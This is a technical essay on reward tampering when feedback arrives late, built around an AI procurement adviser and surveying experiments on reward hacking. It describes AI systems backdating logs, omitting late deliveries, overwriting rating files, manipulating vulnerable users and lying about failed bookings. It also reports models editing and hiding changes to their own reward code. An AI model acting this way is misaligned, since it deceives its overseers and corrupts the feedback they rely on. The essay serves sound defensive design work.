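# Reward Tampering When Feedback Arrives Late: Incentives, Diagnosis and Training Methods

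## Delayed reward and reward tampering

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by scoring its actions and adjusting it so that actions that scored well become more likely. Reward tampering means raising the score by interfering with the scoring instead of by doing the task. When the score arrives long after the action, the agent, or a process it started, has time to interfere with the person who will give the score, the records that person will consult, or the system that stores the result.

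The running example is an AI adviser that helps a company buy parts. On day 0 it recommends a supplier. On day 30 the manager who asked for the recommendation rates the recommendation from 1 to 10, and the rating becomes the adviser's reward. Between those dates the adviser also writes the manager's daily reports and keeps the delivery log, so by day 30 nearly everything the manager knows about the supplier has come through the adviser.

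### Basic terms

An action is one thing the agent does, such as naming a supplier or writing Tuesday's report. The policy is the rule that determines the agent's next action from what it has observed. Training changes the policy to increase the reward, a number that here is the manager's rating. An episode is a stretch of interaction with a start and an end, after which the agent starts afresh. One purchase would be a natural episode for the adviser, though the designer could choose a much shorter one.

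Agents often collect rewards at many steps. Training then aims at the return, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the sum of rewards from the present step onward, each weighted by a power of the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If one step is a day and γ is 0.99, a reward that arrives on day 30 counts toward the day-0 recommendation at about 74% of its value, compared with about 4% if γ is 0.9. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent myopic.

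The rules of chess determine the reward, but no rule determines the quality of a recommendation, so designers ask people to judge it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for language models. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model. Finally, they optimise the first model against the reward model's scores. The adviser's setup is cruder because the manager's rating goes straight to the learning algorithm. The manager is the evaluator, the person or program whose judgement becomes the reward. The feedback channel is everything that carries that judgement to the algorithm: the rating form, the file that stores the number, and the logs behind it.

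### Intended and observed reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the reward that would encourage the intended task from the reward the agent actually receives. The adviser's intended reward is the rating the manager would give on day 30 after reading an accurate log and honest reports. Its observed reward is whatever number reaches the learning algorithm. Suppose the supplier delivered 14 of 20 orders on time, and the manager would give a 5 if they knew this. If the log shows all 20 on time and the manager gives an 8, the intended reward is 5, but the algorithm learns only from the observed reward of 8.

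Textbook reinforcement learning does not allow for that gap. It assumes that the reward the agent observes always matches the true one, which *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls the secure feedback assumption. The assumption holds for a simulated game whose score the player cannot alter. The paper's counterexample is an automated personal assistant, which is similar to the adviser. Because the assistant and its user inhabit the same world, the assistant's actions can change how the user gives feedback later. For instance, it might get the user hooked on addictive games, which would make the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy and so raise the ratings. Kumar and colleagues expect such influenceable feedback to become the norm in important applications, especially when people provide it.

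Current models already show a gap between the two rewards, though not always through interference. *Reward hacking* is the usual umbrella term for getting high reward through behaviour the designer would not want. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), frontier models with no training on the test tasks earned high observed reward while doing poorly on safety objectives hidden from them. Further training on the observed reward reliably raised it, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell.

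### Tampering is different from gaming

A badly specified reward can produce the same gap even when nobody tampers with the scoring. If the manager's form covers only price, the adviser can recommend the cheapest supplier and still get a 9 after the parts break. The log and the reports are accurate, but the rating is high because the form leaves out breakage.

Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, call this reward gaming, the exploitation of a misspecified reward, and reserve "reward tampering" for interference with the process that computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction. It matters because the two problems need different repairs. A better form fixes the price problem, but it helps much less when the adviser keeps the log that the manager uses to fill in the form. Leike and colleagues think gaming can be solved in principle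 by improving the model of what people want, but they leave open whether that works in practice.

Everitt and colleagues define tampering as *inappropriate* influence on the reward process. The adjective matters because the adviser's reports are supposed to influence the manager. A report that accurately records punctual deliveries can legitimately raise the rating. To identify tampering with the reward function, they make the user's assumptions explicit. These are conditions that must hold for the implemented reward to match the intended one, and the agent tampers when it makes one of them fail. For the adviser, the conditions might be that every delivery is logged under its true date and that no report omits a late one.

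As they acknowledge, the mathematical description of a task therefore cannot settle on its own whether tampering occurred. Someone has to specify which parts of the world count as the scoring and what must stay true of them. Under almost any such list, it is hard to decide whether a report that is accurate but always opens with the good news counts as tampering. This makes the definition loose, but a designer can probably accept that, since a designer who cannot write down the conditions does not know what the day-30 rating measures either.

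There is less evidence for outright reward tampering than for reward hacking in general. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. They did so in under 1% of trials in the held-out environments, but neither retraining against gaming nor harmlessness training eliminated the behaviour. The review warns that such a curriculum is artificial and may not arise naturally. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models can tamper with their rewards than that an ordinary adviser will do so.

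### Why designers accept the delay

The manager could rate the recommendation on day 0 without waiting, but would know little about how it will turn out, because late deliveries, broken parts and unexpected invoices all come later.

Spotify faced the same problem with podcasts. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald et al., 2025) describes a recommender whose goal is a user's average engagement over the 60 days after a recommendation. Early listening data arrive quickly but reflect that goal imperfectly, and 60-day data are not yet available for new releases. The algorithm forecasts the 60-day outcome and updates the forecast as engagement data come in. It outperformed relying on short-term proxies or on the delayed reward alone, and Spotify now uses the idea in production.

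Early ratings can also be systematically biased. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on feedback from a larger language model playing the shopper, which gave its ratings at the end of the conversation, before finding out what the purchase was like. They computed the shopper's true utility as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that failed the stated requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. During training, satisfaction ratings rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, when none did.

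OpenAI ran into a milder version of this problem with real users in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update for being overly flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, a move toward scoring responses later.

Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two kinds of delayed reward. In the first, the designer finds it hard to score single steps and gives all the reward at the end, as with a win or loss at chess. In the second, which Liotet calls reward collection delay, each step has a well-defined reward that arrives some steps later. On the standard account, reward collection delay usually slows learning but does not change final performance.

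That conclusion is fair as long as the number does not change before it arrives. In the Spotify model, nothing the recommender does later can change it, because a user's engagement depends only on the recommendation that user received. After making the recommendation, the recommender only observes. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli et al., 2023) gives two reasons why an outcome may come late. Success may need further actions, as when an agent must pick up a key now to open a door later. Or the outcome may only be observed late, and nothing the agent does in between affects it much. The adviser's case fits neither description well, because its reports and log entries do not affect the supplier's performance but can change the rating a great deal.

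### Three intervals

Discussions of delayed reward often run together three lengths of time.

The length of the episode is how long the agent interacts before it starts afresh. The feedback delay is the time between an action and the moment its reward is fixed, after which nobody will change it. If the manager may revise the rating until day 60, the delay is 60 days. The span of credit is how far ahead the learning algorithm looks for other rewards to count in an action's favour. The discount factor usually sets this span.

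A designer can vary them separately. Here are four ways to train the adviser:

| Training scheme | Episode | Feedback delay for the recommendation | Span of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager scores each day's work that day; later scores count toward earlier actions | 30 days | Same day | Up to 30 days |
| The manager scores each day's work that day; each score counts only for that day's action | 30 days | Same day | None |
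| The adviser studies the bids and recommends within an hour; the manager rates at once | 1 hour | Under an hour | None |
| The adviser studies the bids and recommends within an hour; the manager rates on day 30 | 1 hour | 30 days | None |

In the last row, the following month affects the reward, although the specification "one-hour episodes, discount factor zero" misleads people into thinking it can't. The engineers record the day-30 rating as the reward for the recommendation itself, so the discount factor does not reduce it, and the rating depends on thirty days of events. The adviser could influence the rating in many ways. Suppose that during its hour it also sets up the template for the daily reports, and the template has no line for late deliveries. After the episode ends, the reports go out for a month, perhaps written by a different program, the manager forms a good impression, and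 the rating is high. Training then makes such templates more likely, although the adviser took no action after the first hour.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes the intuitive episode, the natural-seeming unit that designers choose to call an episode, from the incentivized episode, the stretch of time over which training actively penalises a model for failing to optimise. To find the incentivized episode, one asks how late a consequence can occur and still causally affect updates to the policy. A training run from 1 January to 1 July cannot have an incentivized episode longer than six months, because nothing after 1 July affected an update. The adviser in the table's last row has an intuitive episode of one hour but, by this test, an incentivized episode of thirty days.

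Even when rewards arrive promptly, an agent can learn to favor later episodes over the current one. Carlsmith discusses a game in which each day is an episode, and the agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. A simple policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly toward actions that scored well, learns to take the point, as the designer's choice of episode would suggest. But Krueger and colleagues found in 2020 that Q-learning, which estimates each action's value, sometimes settled on giving, even though the algorithm ignored rewards from future episodes. In one set of five Q-learning agents, two gave almost 90% of the time.

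Shortening the span of credit does not shorten the feedback delay. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to handle loan applications in two steps, first rewriting an application without the applicant's nationality and then deciding on the loan. When each step was trained only on its own score, the model did not hide the nationality in the rewritten text. When the researchers instead had a frozen model make the loan decision and used the result as the first step's score, the model did hide it, even though the span of credit was as short as before.

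An agent has an incentive to tamper, in the sense Everitt and colleagues use, when it can interfere with the scoring and doing so would raise its observed reward. The agent does not need to want or plan to tamper. Whoever designs the adviser's training needs to know which of the three intervals creates that incentive, and how to remove it without going back to having the manager rate a supplier on day 0, before the supplier has delivered anything.

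## Listing what an agent can influence before its reward arrives

The adviser can interfere with its rating only through things that it, or something it made, affects before the rating becomes final. A designer can list these things before training starts, and the list is usually longer than the adviser's job description suggests.

### Drawing up the list

The first step is a timeline that runs from the action the reward will reinforce until the training program has read the reward, which is often some time after the evaluator gives it. Suppose the manager fills in the form on day 30, the form saves the rating to a file in a shared folder, and the training program copies the folder on day 32. Several programs can overwrite the file during those two days, so the timeline has to run to day 32.

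The next step is to go through the timeline and list every contact the agent has with the scoring process. The agent's own actions are easy to list. The list should also include things the agent produces that keep working after it has stopped, such as a spreadsheet formula or a standing request that the warehouse clerk enter deliveries in a certain way. Each entry should record how often the contact happens before the reward is final and whether the evaluator has another source for the same information. A manager who gets 29 daily reports from the adviser and never speaks to the warehouse is much easier to mislead than one who walks past the loading bay every morning.

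Finally, sort the contacts by what they change. A contact goes under the evaluator if it changes what the scorer believes or wants, under the channel if it changes a record or a number on its way to the algorithm, and under the measured outcome if it changes the events that the score is about. For the adviser, part of the list might look like this:

| When | Contact | Opening | Honest use | Tampering |
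|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Written case for the supplier | Evaluator | Forecast deliveries as well as it can | Forecast badly on purpose, so that ordinary deliveries impress |
| Days 1–29 | 29 daily reports | Evaluator | Report what arrived | Leave out late orders |
| Days 1–29 | Delivery log | Channel | Enter true dates | Backdate late orders |
| Days 1–29 | Messages to the supplier | Measured outcome | Chase late orders | Arrange token deliveries that count as punctual |
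| Days 30–32 | Ratings file in the shared folder | Channel | None | Change the number |
| Later months | Old reports, reused to train a reward model | Evaluator | Serve as good examples | Tie good reporting to praise for one brand |

Some contacts fit two headings. The delivery log, for instance, affects both the manager's beliefs and the record. It helps to classify such a contact by what would fix the problem. If having someone else keep the log would fix it, the log belongs under the channel.

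*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit their rewards, uses a similar classification. It separates exploits of the evaluator, such as manipulating a judge, from exploits of the environment, which covers tools, logs, tests and observation channels. The environment is too broad a category for an audit because it includes both the adviser's permission to write to the ratings file, which an engineer can remove, and its contact with the supplier, which it needs to do its job.

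### When changing the outcome is the task

The measured outcome causes most of the trouble in practice, because the company hired the adviser to change it. If the adviser phones the supplier about a late order and the order then arrives on time, the rating rises, as it should. Tampering makes the measurement differ from the outcome, for example when the log shows that all 20 orders arrived on time but only 14 did.

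One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the action would still raise the rating if the deliveries stayed the same. The phone call would not, because it raises the rating only by changing the deliveries. Backdating would, but so would some honest repairs. Suppose the warehouse scanner has an inaccurate clock and recorded only 12 punctual orders. An adviser that corrects the log to 14 raises its rating without changing any delivery, and makes the log more accurate. So the auditor also needs to ask whether the action brought the measurement closer to the actual outcome or further from it.

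Asking that question about one action at a time can still mislead. Suppose the log contains three errors that favor the supplier and three that count against it, so they cancel out and the total of 14 is correct. The adviser finds all six but corrects only the three that hurt its own rating. Each correction is accurate, so an auditor who checks only the changed entries will find nothing wrong, even though the log now shows 17.

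Other actions change both the outcome and what the measurement means. The adviser might ask the supplier to send one box of each order by the due date and the rest whenever it is ready. If the log counts an order as delivered when the first box arrives, it will accurately show 20 out of 20. Whether this is tampering, in the sense from Everitt and colleagues used in the previous section, depends on the conditions the designer wrote down. If one of them was "a logged delivery means a complete order", the adviser has tampered by making that condition false. If the supplier had always split its orders, the condition was false from the start, and an adviser that picked this supplier for its good delivery log was gaming a bad measure rather than tampering. Cases involving sensors are usually easier to classify. In a gridworld built by Farquhar and colleagues, for example, an agent can block the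 camera that watches it, which nobody would call part of the task.

### A small model of delay

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows why the length of the delay might matter. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and honest work earns 0.6. At each step before the rating becomes final, the agent has a 5% chance of finding a way to raise it to 1, where it then stays.

The chance that every one of D steps fails is 0.95^D, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^D. A success is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Hence

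expected gain = 0.4 × (1 − 0.95^D)

Suppose the agent incurs a one-time penalty of 0.05 at the start for attempting to tamper, whether or not it succeeds. With a delay of D = 2 steps, the gain from tampering is 0.039, which is less than the penalty. With D = 3 the gain is 0.057, so tampering raises the agent's net reward for delays of three steps or more.

Discounting seems to offer a way out. The table applies a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

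| Delay D | Gain from tampering | Same gain, discounted | Honest reward, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 300 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The discounted gain from tampering peaks at a delay of about 35 steps and falls below 0.05, the minimum that makes tampering worthwhile, at 207 steps. At 300 steps tampering is no longer worthwhile, but hardly anything else is either. If a careful comparison of the bids has the same 0.05 minimum and raises the honest rating by 0.2, its discounted gain is about 0.15 at a delay of 30 steps and about 0.01 at 300, where the agent no longer has a reason to make the comparison. The undiscounted column applies to the one-hour adviser rated on day 30, because its reward is not discounted.

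The result depends on several assumptions that may not hold in a real case. The weakest is probably that the agent gives up reward only once, regardless of how many attempts it makes. If it gives up reward on every attempt, trying is worthwhile only when that amount is less than the expected gain of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. An attempt that uses up 0.05 is then never worthwhile, however long the delay, while one that uses up 0.01 is worthwhile even when the delay is a single step. The delay affects the agent's total gain but not whether it should try.

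Influence is also permanent in this model. If a raised rating had a 20% chance of slipping back at each step, and the agent could try again, the expected gain would level off at 0.08 and be nearly there by step 10. The model also leaves out the possibility of the agent being caught, although a longer delay gives the manager more days to visit the warehouse. The chance of success stays at 5% after any number of failures, whereas a manager who has ignored twenty slanted reports will probably ignore the next. Finally, the calculation gives the expected gain from influencing the rating, but a training algorithm can reinforce that behaviour only if the agent has tried it at some point.

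### Evidence on influencing the evaluator

Language models readily learn to manipulate the people who score them, at least when those people are simulated. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) started with a safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both sets, and repeated the cycle with the updated model.

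One of their four settings is a small version of the adviser's problem. A user who is undecided about something harmful, such as skipping a dose of transplant medication, asks the chatbot for advice, acts, and then continues the conversation. The researchers gave users who took the harmful action a pleasant experience, which tended to raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the harmful action. The advice raised the reward, which arrived one turn later, by changing the state of the user who gave it.

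In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to drink, steal or gamble. Most rated it well for good advice. When the researchers made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that those users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urge, the trained model encouraged them and behaved well with the rest. It could tell them apart because its notes described the gameable users as gullible.

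Critics objected that labelling users as gullible amounted to telling the model whom to manipulate. Co-author Micah Carroll conceded that the label was a poor design choice but argued that it probably made the result harder to obtain, since a safety-trained model starts out more careful with a gullible user. Follow-up experiments support this. When half the users were gameable and differed from the rest only in their favourite colour, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the gullibility label. Without a clear cue, the model still targeted gameable users, but less accurately. In the two hardest versions, where opening messages differed subtly or not at all, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with other users.

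Ordinary tests may not catch this, since the 2% model scored about the same on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity as it did before training. Mixing in safety data did not help much, even when it made up 75% of the training examples.

Williams and colleagues call the behaviour feedback gaming and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to users, such as to their values. Under the wider definition used here, the manager's altered belief about a supplier would count as tampering even if it lasted only until the form was filled in. The larger limitation of their study is that it included no real users.

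Meta has tried something similar with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which chatbot replies would get a heart emoji. They then used it to train chatbots at two strengths, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared the resulting models with a baseline on at least a million live prompts each. Hearts rose by 9.7% under the weaker setting and 28% under the stronger. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a chat, and the trained models said goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% under the weaker setting and 2.8% under the stronger, and both models asked about half as many follow-up questions. In a few conversations, the more strongly trained model said goodbye at every turn.

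This is much milder than manipulating a vulnerable person, but I would still count it as the evaluator opening, because the model brings about the moment when people like to give hearts. OpenAI's trouble with the flattering GPT-4o update had a related source. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

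An agent can also influence a reward model that has not been trained yet. The reward model learns from people's choices between the language model's own answers, and those choices show which answer a person preferred but not why. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, exploited this by training a model to produce good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that did not. They then had GPT-4.1 rank the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer contained the keyword in 41.21% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. Human raters produced a similar imbalance.

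After reinforcement learning on those preferences, the share of answers with the keyword rose from 0.194 to 1.00. Generating 16 answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest raised the share from 0.20 to 0.60. The same selection method also amplified sexist claims and promotion of Nike. When the researchers removed the link between the keyword and quality, the effect disappeared.

Hahm and colleagues built that link in deliberately and leave open whether ordinary training ever produces such a link, so their experiment is better evidence about the evaluator than about the agent. If a company trains next year's reward model on its manager's favourite reports, the model will pick up whatever else those reports have in common. That is why the audit table has a row for later months. The reward for one recommendation may be final on day 32 while the reports behind it still affect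 later scores.

### Evidence on the channel

The best-known experiment on the channel is in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024). The training tasks ranged from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. Given access to a copy of its own training code, the model then edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%) and hid the edit in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials.

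The checklist is more like the adviser's delivery log than the code is, and the models needed less training to tamper with it. Models that had learned flattery went on to alter the checklist without training on that task. However, the researchers had told the model that it was in training and given it a private scratchpad, and the company drew no conclusions about the models then in public use.

The 0.14% measures how often the model tried to tamper, while the 5% in the toy calculation is the chance that an attempt succeeds. A rare behaviour can become common once training reinforces it. This experiment could not show that because, as Hahm and colleagues point out, the files the model edited played no part in its actual training. Kumar and colleagues' REALab puts the feedback inside the simulated world where the agent acts, so researchers can observe whether training reinforces tampering.

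Williams and colleagues found manipulation easy to produce, while Denison and colleagues found reward editing rare. micahcarroll guesses that exploration was harder in Denison and colleagues' earlier experiment. A slightly more flattering reply earns a slightly higher rating, so training can proceed in small steps, whereas a model that has half-edited its reward function gains nothing. If this is right, the adviser is less likely to learn to overwrite its rating file than to slant its 29 reports a little more each week. I would still lock the file, because it is much easier to secure than the reports.

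By 2026 the concern had moved from experiments that staged access to code to the tools agents ordinarily work with. Wang and colleagues list rewriting tests and exploiting logs among the typical patterns for coding and tool-using agents. A coding agent can often edit the tests used to judge its work, much as the adviser can edit the log.

### Evidence on the measured outcome

In a third setting from Williams and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot to book a restaurant table or a flight, but the booking tool always fails and the user cannot see that. Users tended to rate the chatbot lower when it mentioned the error, and with training it learned to say that the booking had gone through. The booking failed whether or not the chatbot admitted it, so the rating depended on what the user had been told rather than on the outcome.

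The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. When one user who wanted a film festival pass wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring, the chatbot said they could be and that a trailer might be a better start. This is harder to classify than the lie because the user no longer wants the pass. Not getting it no longer counts as a failure, so the user's rating is in a sense accurate.

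A longer delay would help mainly in the restaurant case. If the customer gave the rating after the dinner, the lie would get a terrible score. The festival-goer who stayed at home would have nothing to discover, and might still be grateful a month later. Waiting therefore protects against claims that events will contradict, but does little about influence on what the evaluator wants.

### Whether more time means more influence

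A large field experiment suggests that a month of covert influence does not achieve much more than an afternoon, or at least that days are the wrong unit for the steps in the toy calculation. That calculation gives the agent a fresh chance at every step, so if steps are days, it predicts a much larger effect after a month.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot for the same period, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them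 by 0.36. On a yes-or-no policy question, those effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of time. The covert chatbot had to stay hidden and wait for an opening, since people rarely discuss economic policy while asking for recipes. Either handicap could explain the small effect. But the result does rule out the simple assumption that eight weeks of access is dangerous because of its length alone.

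How much the agent can tell people seems to matter more. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as the canvassers. Much of the advantage came from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached human experts matched it.

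Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that such results have not carried over outside the studies, where he finds no evidence of AI persuasion. One reason, based on the field experiment, is that a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. The adviser's manager, however, has to read the reports as part of the job, all of them concern the supplier, and the manager probably began with no firm opinion about the supplier's punctuality. I expect the adviser to have more influence per week than the covert chatbot, although none of these experiments tested a manager reading reports.

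Evidence from training also weighs against a simple effect of time. Williams and colleagues optimised over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They blame unstable training and expect better methods to make long-horizon manipulation more effective, which may well be right but has not yet been shown.

The toy calculation still works if D counts contacts instead of days. Over eight weeks, a chatbot that finds four occasions to raise its subject has an expected gain of 0.07, whereas one that finds an occasion every day has 0.38. The adviser's 29 reports give 0.31. If it sent the manager one report a month, the figure would fall to 0.02, even with the rating still on day 30. The real reduction would be smaller if that single report were 29 pages long, since much of the persuasive effect appears to come from the quantity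 of information. A short report with a fixed format would be safer, especially if the warehouse also sent the manager its own count of late deliveries.

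## Drawing a causal influence diagram and reading the incentives from it

The audit list records what the adviser can change before its reward is final, but not whether changing any of it would increase that reward. A designer can answer part of that question before training starts by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph of decisions, chance events and rewards whose arrows show what can affect what.

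Decision analysts first used influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used them to predict the behaviour of systems trained to maximise an objective. Besides reward tampering, researchers have applied them to recommenders that polarise their users and to definitions of deception and manipulation (*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, 2026).

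### Nodes and arrows

Squares (decision nodes) stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds (utility nodes) for the rewards it maximises, and circles (chance nodes) for everything else, such as the deliveries and the manager's opinion. A solid arrow into a circle or a diamond means that the node it comes from may directly affect the node it points to. A dotted arrow into a square is an information link, which means that the agent knows the value of the node it comes from when it makes the decision. The policy can use only the information from these links. If the adviser reads the suppliers' bids before recommending one, a dotted arrow runs from the bids to the recommendation.

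Arrows may not form a loop. The manager's opinion affects what the manager asks the adviser, the answer goes into the next report, and the report affects the manager's later opinion. The designer avoids a loop by drawing separate circles for the opinion on day 10 and the opinion on day 11. Arrows also may not leave a diamond, so if the company posts ratings where suppliers can read them, the posted number needs its own circle.

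The arrows a designer leaves out matter more than the ones they draw, because omitting an arrow rules out a direct effect, while drawing it only allows for one.

### The path criterion

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when influencing that variable is a means of raising its reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive if and only if following the arrows can lead from the decision, through the variable, to a reward.

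One example is a recommender that is rewarded for clicks. The posts it chooses affect the user's opinions, and those opinions affect the clicks, so the diagram shows that the recommender may have an incentive to change the user's opinions. Posts that stir up strong emotion might make a user's clicks easier to predict.

The path has to start at the decision because an agent cannot use what it cannot affect. A port strike would delay the parts and lower the adviser's rating, but nothing the adviser decides will cause or prevent a strike. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, added this requirement because under an earlier definition a chess program always had an incentive for its opponent to resign on the next move, even with no way to bring it about.

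The formal definition compares two expected rewards, given what the agent knows when it decides:

E[U with X as decision d would have made it] ≠ E[U]

U is the total reward under an optimal policy. On the left, X takes the value that some other decision d would have given it, and everything else stays the same. The agent has an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d makes the two sides differ.

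Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain this by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. The first affects the world only through X, and the second affects it in every other way. In the earlier example, X is the log, and showing 20 punctual orders instead of 14 raises the manager's rating from 5 to 8. If backdating carries no penalty, the adviser's best policy is to backdate and get a rating of 8. If the first copy is switched to true dates and the second is left unchanged, the rating drops to 5, so the adviser has an instrumental control incentive on the log.

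The definition leaves out side effects, so a variable that passes the test may still be harmed. If the best supplier's lorries block a neighbour's entrance every Tuesday, every best policy blocks the entrance. The adviser has no incentive to cause this, because the blocking does not improve the rating.

The theorem assumes a single decision, variables with finitely many possible values, and arrows that capture the full causal structure. Ratings from 1 to 10 and counts of deliveries meet the second condition. The adviser doesn't meet the first, since it makes a recommendation, writes 29 reports and logs every delivery. Everitt, Fox and colleagues handle multiple decisions either by assuming that all but one follow a fixed policy, or by treating the whole policy as one decision, made at the start, about how to act in every possible situation. The whole-policy version makes a better first drawing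 because it leaves nothing out, though it cannot show which of the adviser's decisions an incentive belongs to.

### The adviser's diagram

In the diagram for the day-30 rating, the square marked "recommendation" includes the supplier's name, the written case for that supplier, and the adviser's policy for the reports, the log and the files over the following month.

| Node | Shape | Arrows into it come from |
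|---|---|---|
| Bids | Circle | Nothing |
| Recommendation | Square | Bids (dotted) |
| True outcome | Circle | Bids, recommendation |
| Delivery log | Circle | True outcome, recommendation |
| Daily reports | Circle | True outcome, recommendation |
| Manager's judgement on day 30 | Circle | Delivery log, daily reports, recommendation |
| Rating form | Circle | Manager's judgement, recommendation |
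| Reward | Diamond | Rating form |

In this version, the manager never visits the warehouse, so no arrow goes directly from the true outcome to the judgement. An arrow goes from the recommendation to the rating form because the adviser can write to the shared folder that holds the number.

Six directed paths lead from the recommendation to the reward. The company is paying for two of them:

- Recommendation → true outcome → delivery log → judgement → form → reward
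- Recommendation → true outcome → daily reports → judgement → form → reward

A good supplier delivers on time, the log and the reports record it, and the manager gives a higher rating. Another three paths are openings for tampering:

- Recommendation → daily reports → judgement → form → reward (the reports leave out late orders)
- Recommendation → delivery log → judgement → form → reward (the adviser backdates late orders)
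- Recommendation → form → reward (the adviser changes the number)

The last path, recommendation → judgement → form → reward, is the effect of the written case on the manager, who read it on day 0 and may still be influenced by it on day 30. An accurate case ought to influence the manager, so this path carries both honest and dishonest persuasion.

By the criterion, the adviser can have a control incentive on every circle except the bids. This result is too coarse to act on because it includes the true outcome, which the company wants the adviser to influence. The log would also still meet the criterion if the adviser lost access to it, because the deliveries would still determine its entries. The designer needs to know which paths from the recommendation to the reward avoid the true outcome. A quick way to find them is to cover that circle and trace the paths that remain. Each one is a way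 to raise the rating without changing any deliveries.

The finger test flags some honest acts, such as correcting the log when the warehouse scanner's clock is wrong. It also misses some dishonest ones. If the adviser asks the supplier for token deliveries that count as punctual, its influence runs through the true outcome, which the finger covers. Gaming generally looks the same as doing the task on such a diagram, because the fault lies in what the form rewards, which the arrows don't show.

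To find which decision creates an incentive, the designer can draw a second diagram in which the square covers only the supplier's name and the written case, and a fixed, honest program writes the reports and keeps the log. The reports and the log then depend only on what the supplier delivers. If that program also has sole access to the shared folder, only the outcome paths and the written case remain. Most of the tampering incentive therefore comes from the month of record-keeping. The second diagram is accurate only if the record-keeping policy is fixed, which it isn't if the same training run shapes both the recommendation and the reports.

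Dotted arrows create a milder incentive. Suppose the adviser sends each supplier a questionnaire before recommending one, and nobody else reads the answers. Every path from the answers to the reward then passes through the adviser's own decision. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that the only reason to influence such a variable is to make it more informative. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) calls this an incentive for information, as opposed to direct control. Designers usually welcome it, although an agent could seek information by interrogating people forcefully.

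### Moving the rating to day 0

Now suppose that on day 0 the manager reads the recommendation and the bids and fills in the form, and the training program copies the number. An arrow cannot run backwards in time, so nothing that happens after the program copies the number can lie on a path to the reward. The reports and the log stay in the diagram, and the manager still reads them, but no arrow leads from them to the diamond.

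| Path from the recommendation to the reward | Rating on day 30 | Rating on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Through the true outcome | Present | Gone |
| Through the daily reports | Present | Gone |
| Through the delivery log | Present | Gone |
| Straight to the rating form | Present | Gone if the program copies the number before the adviser can reach it |
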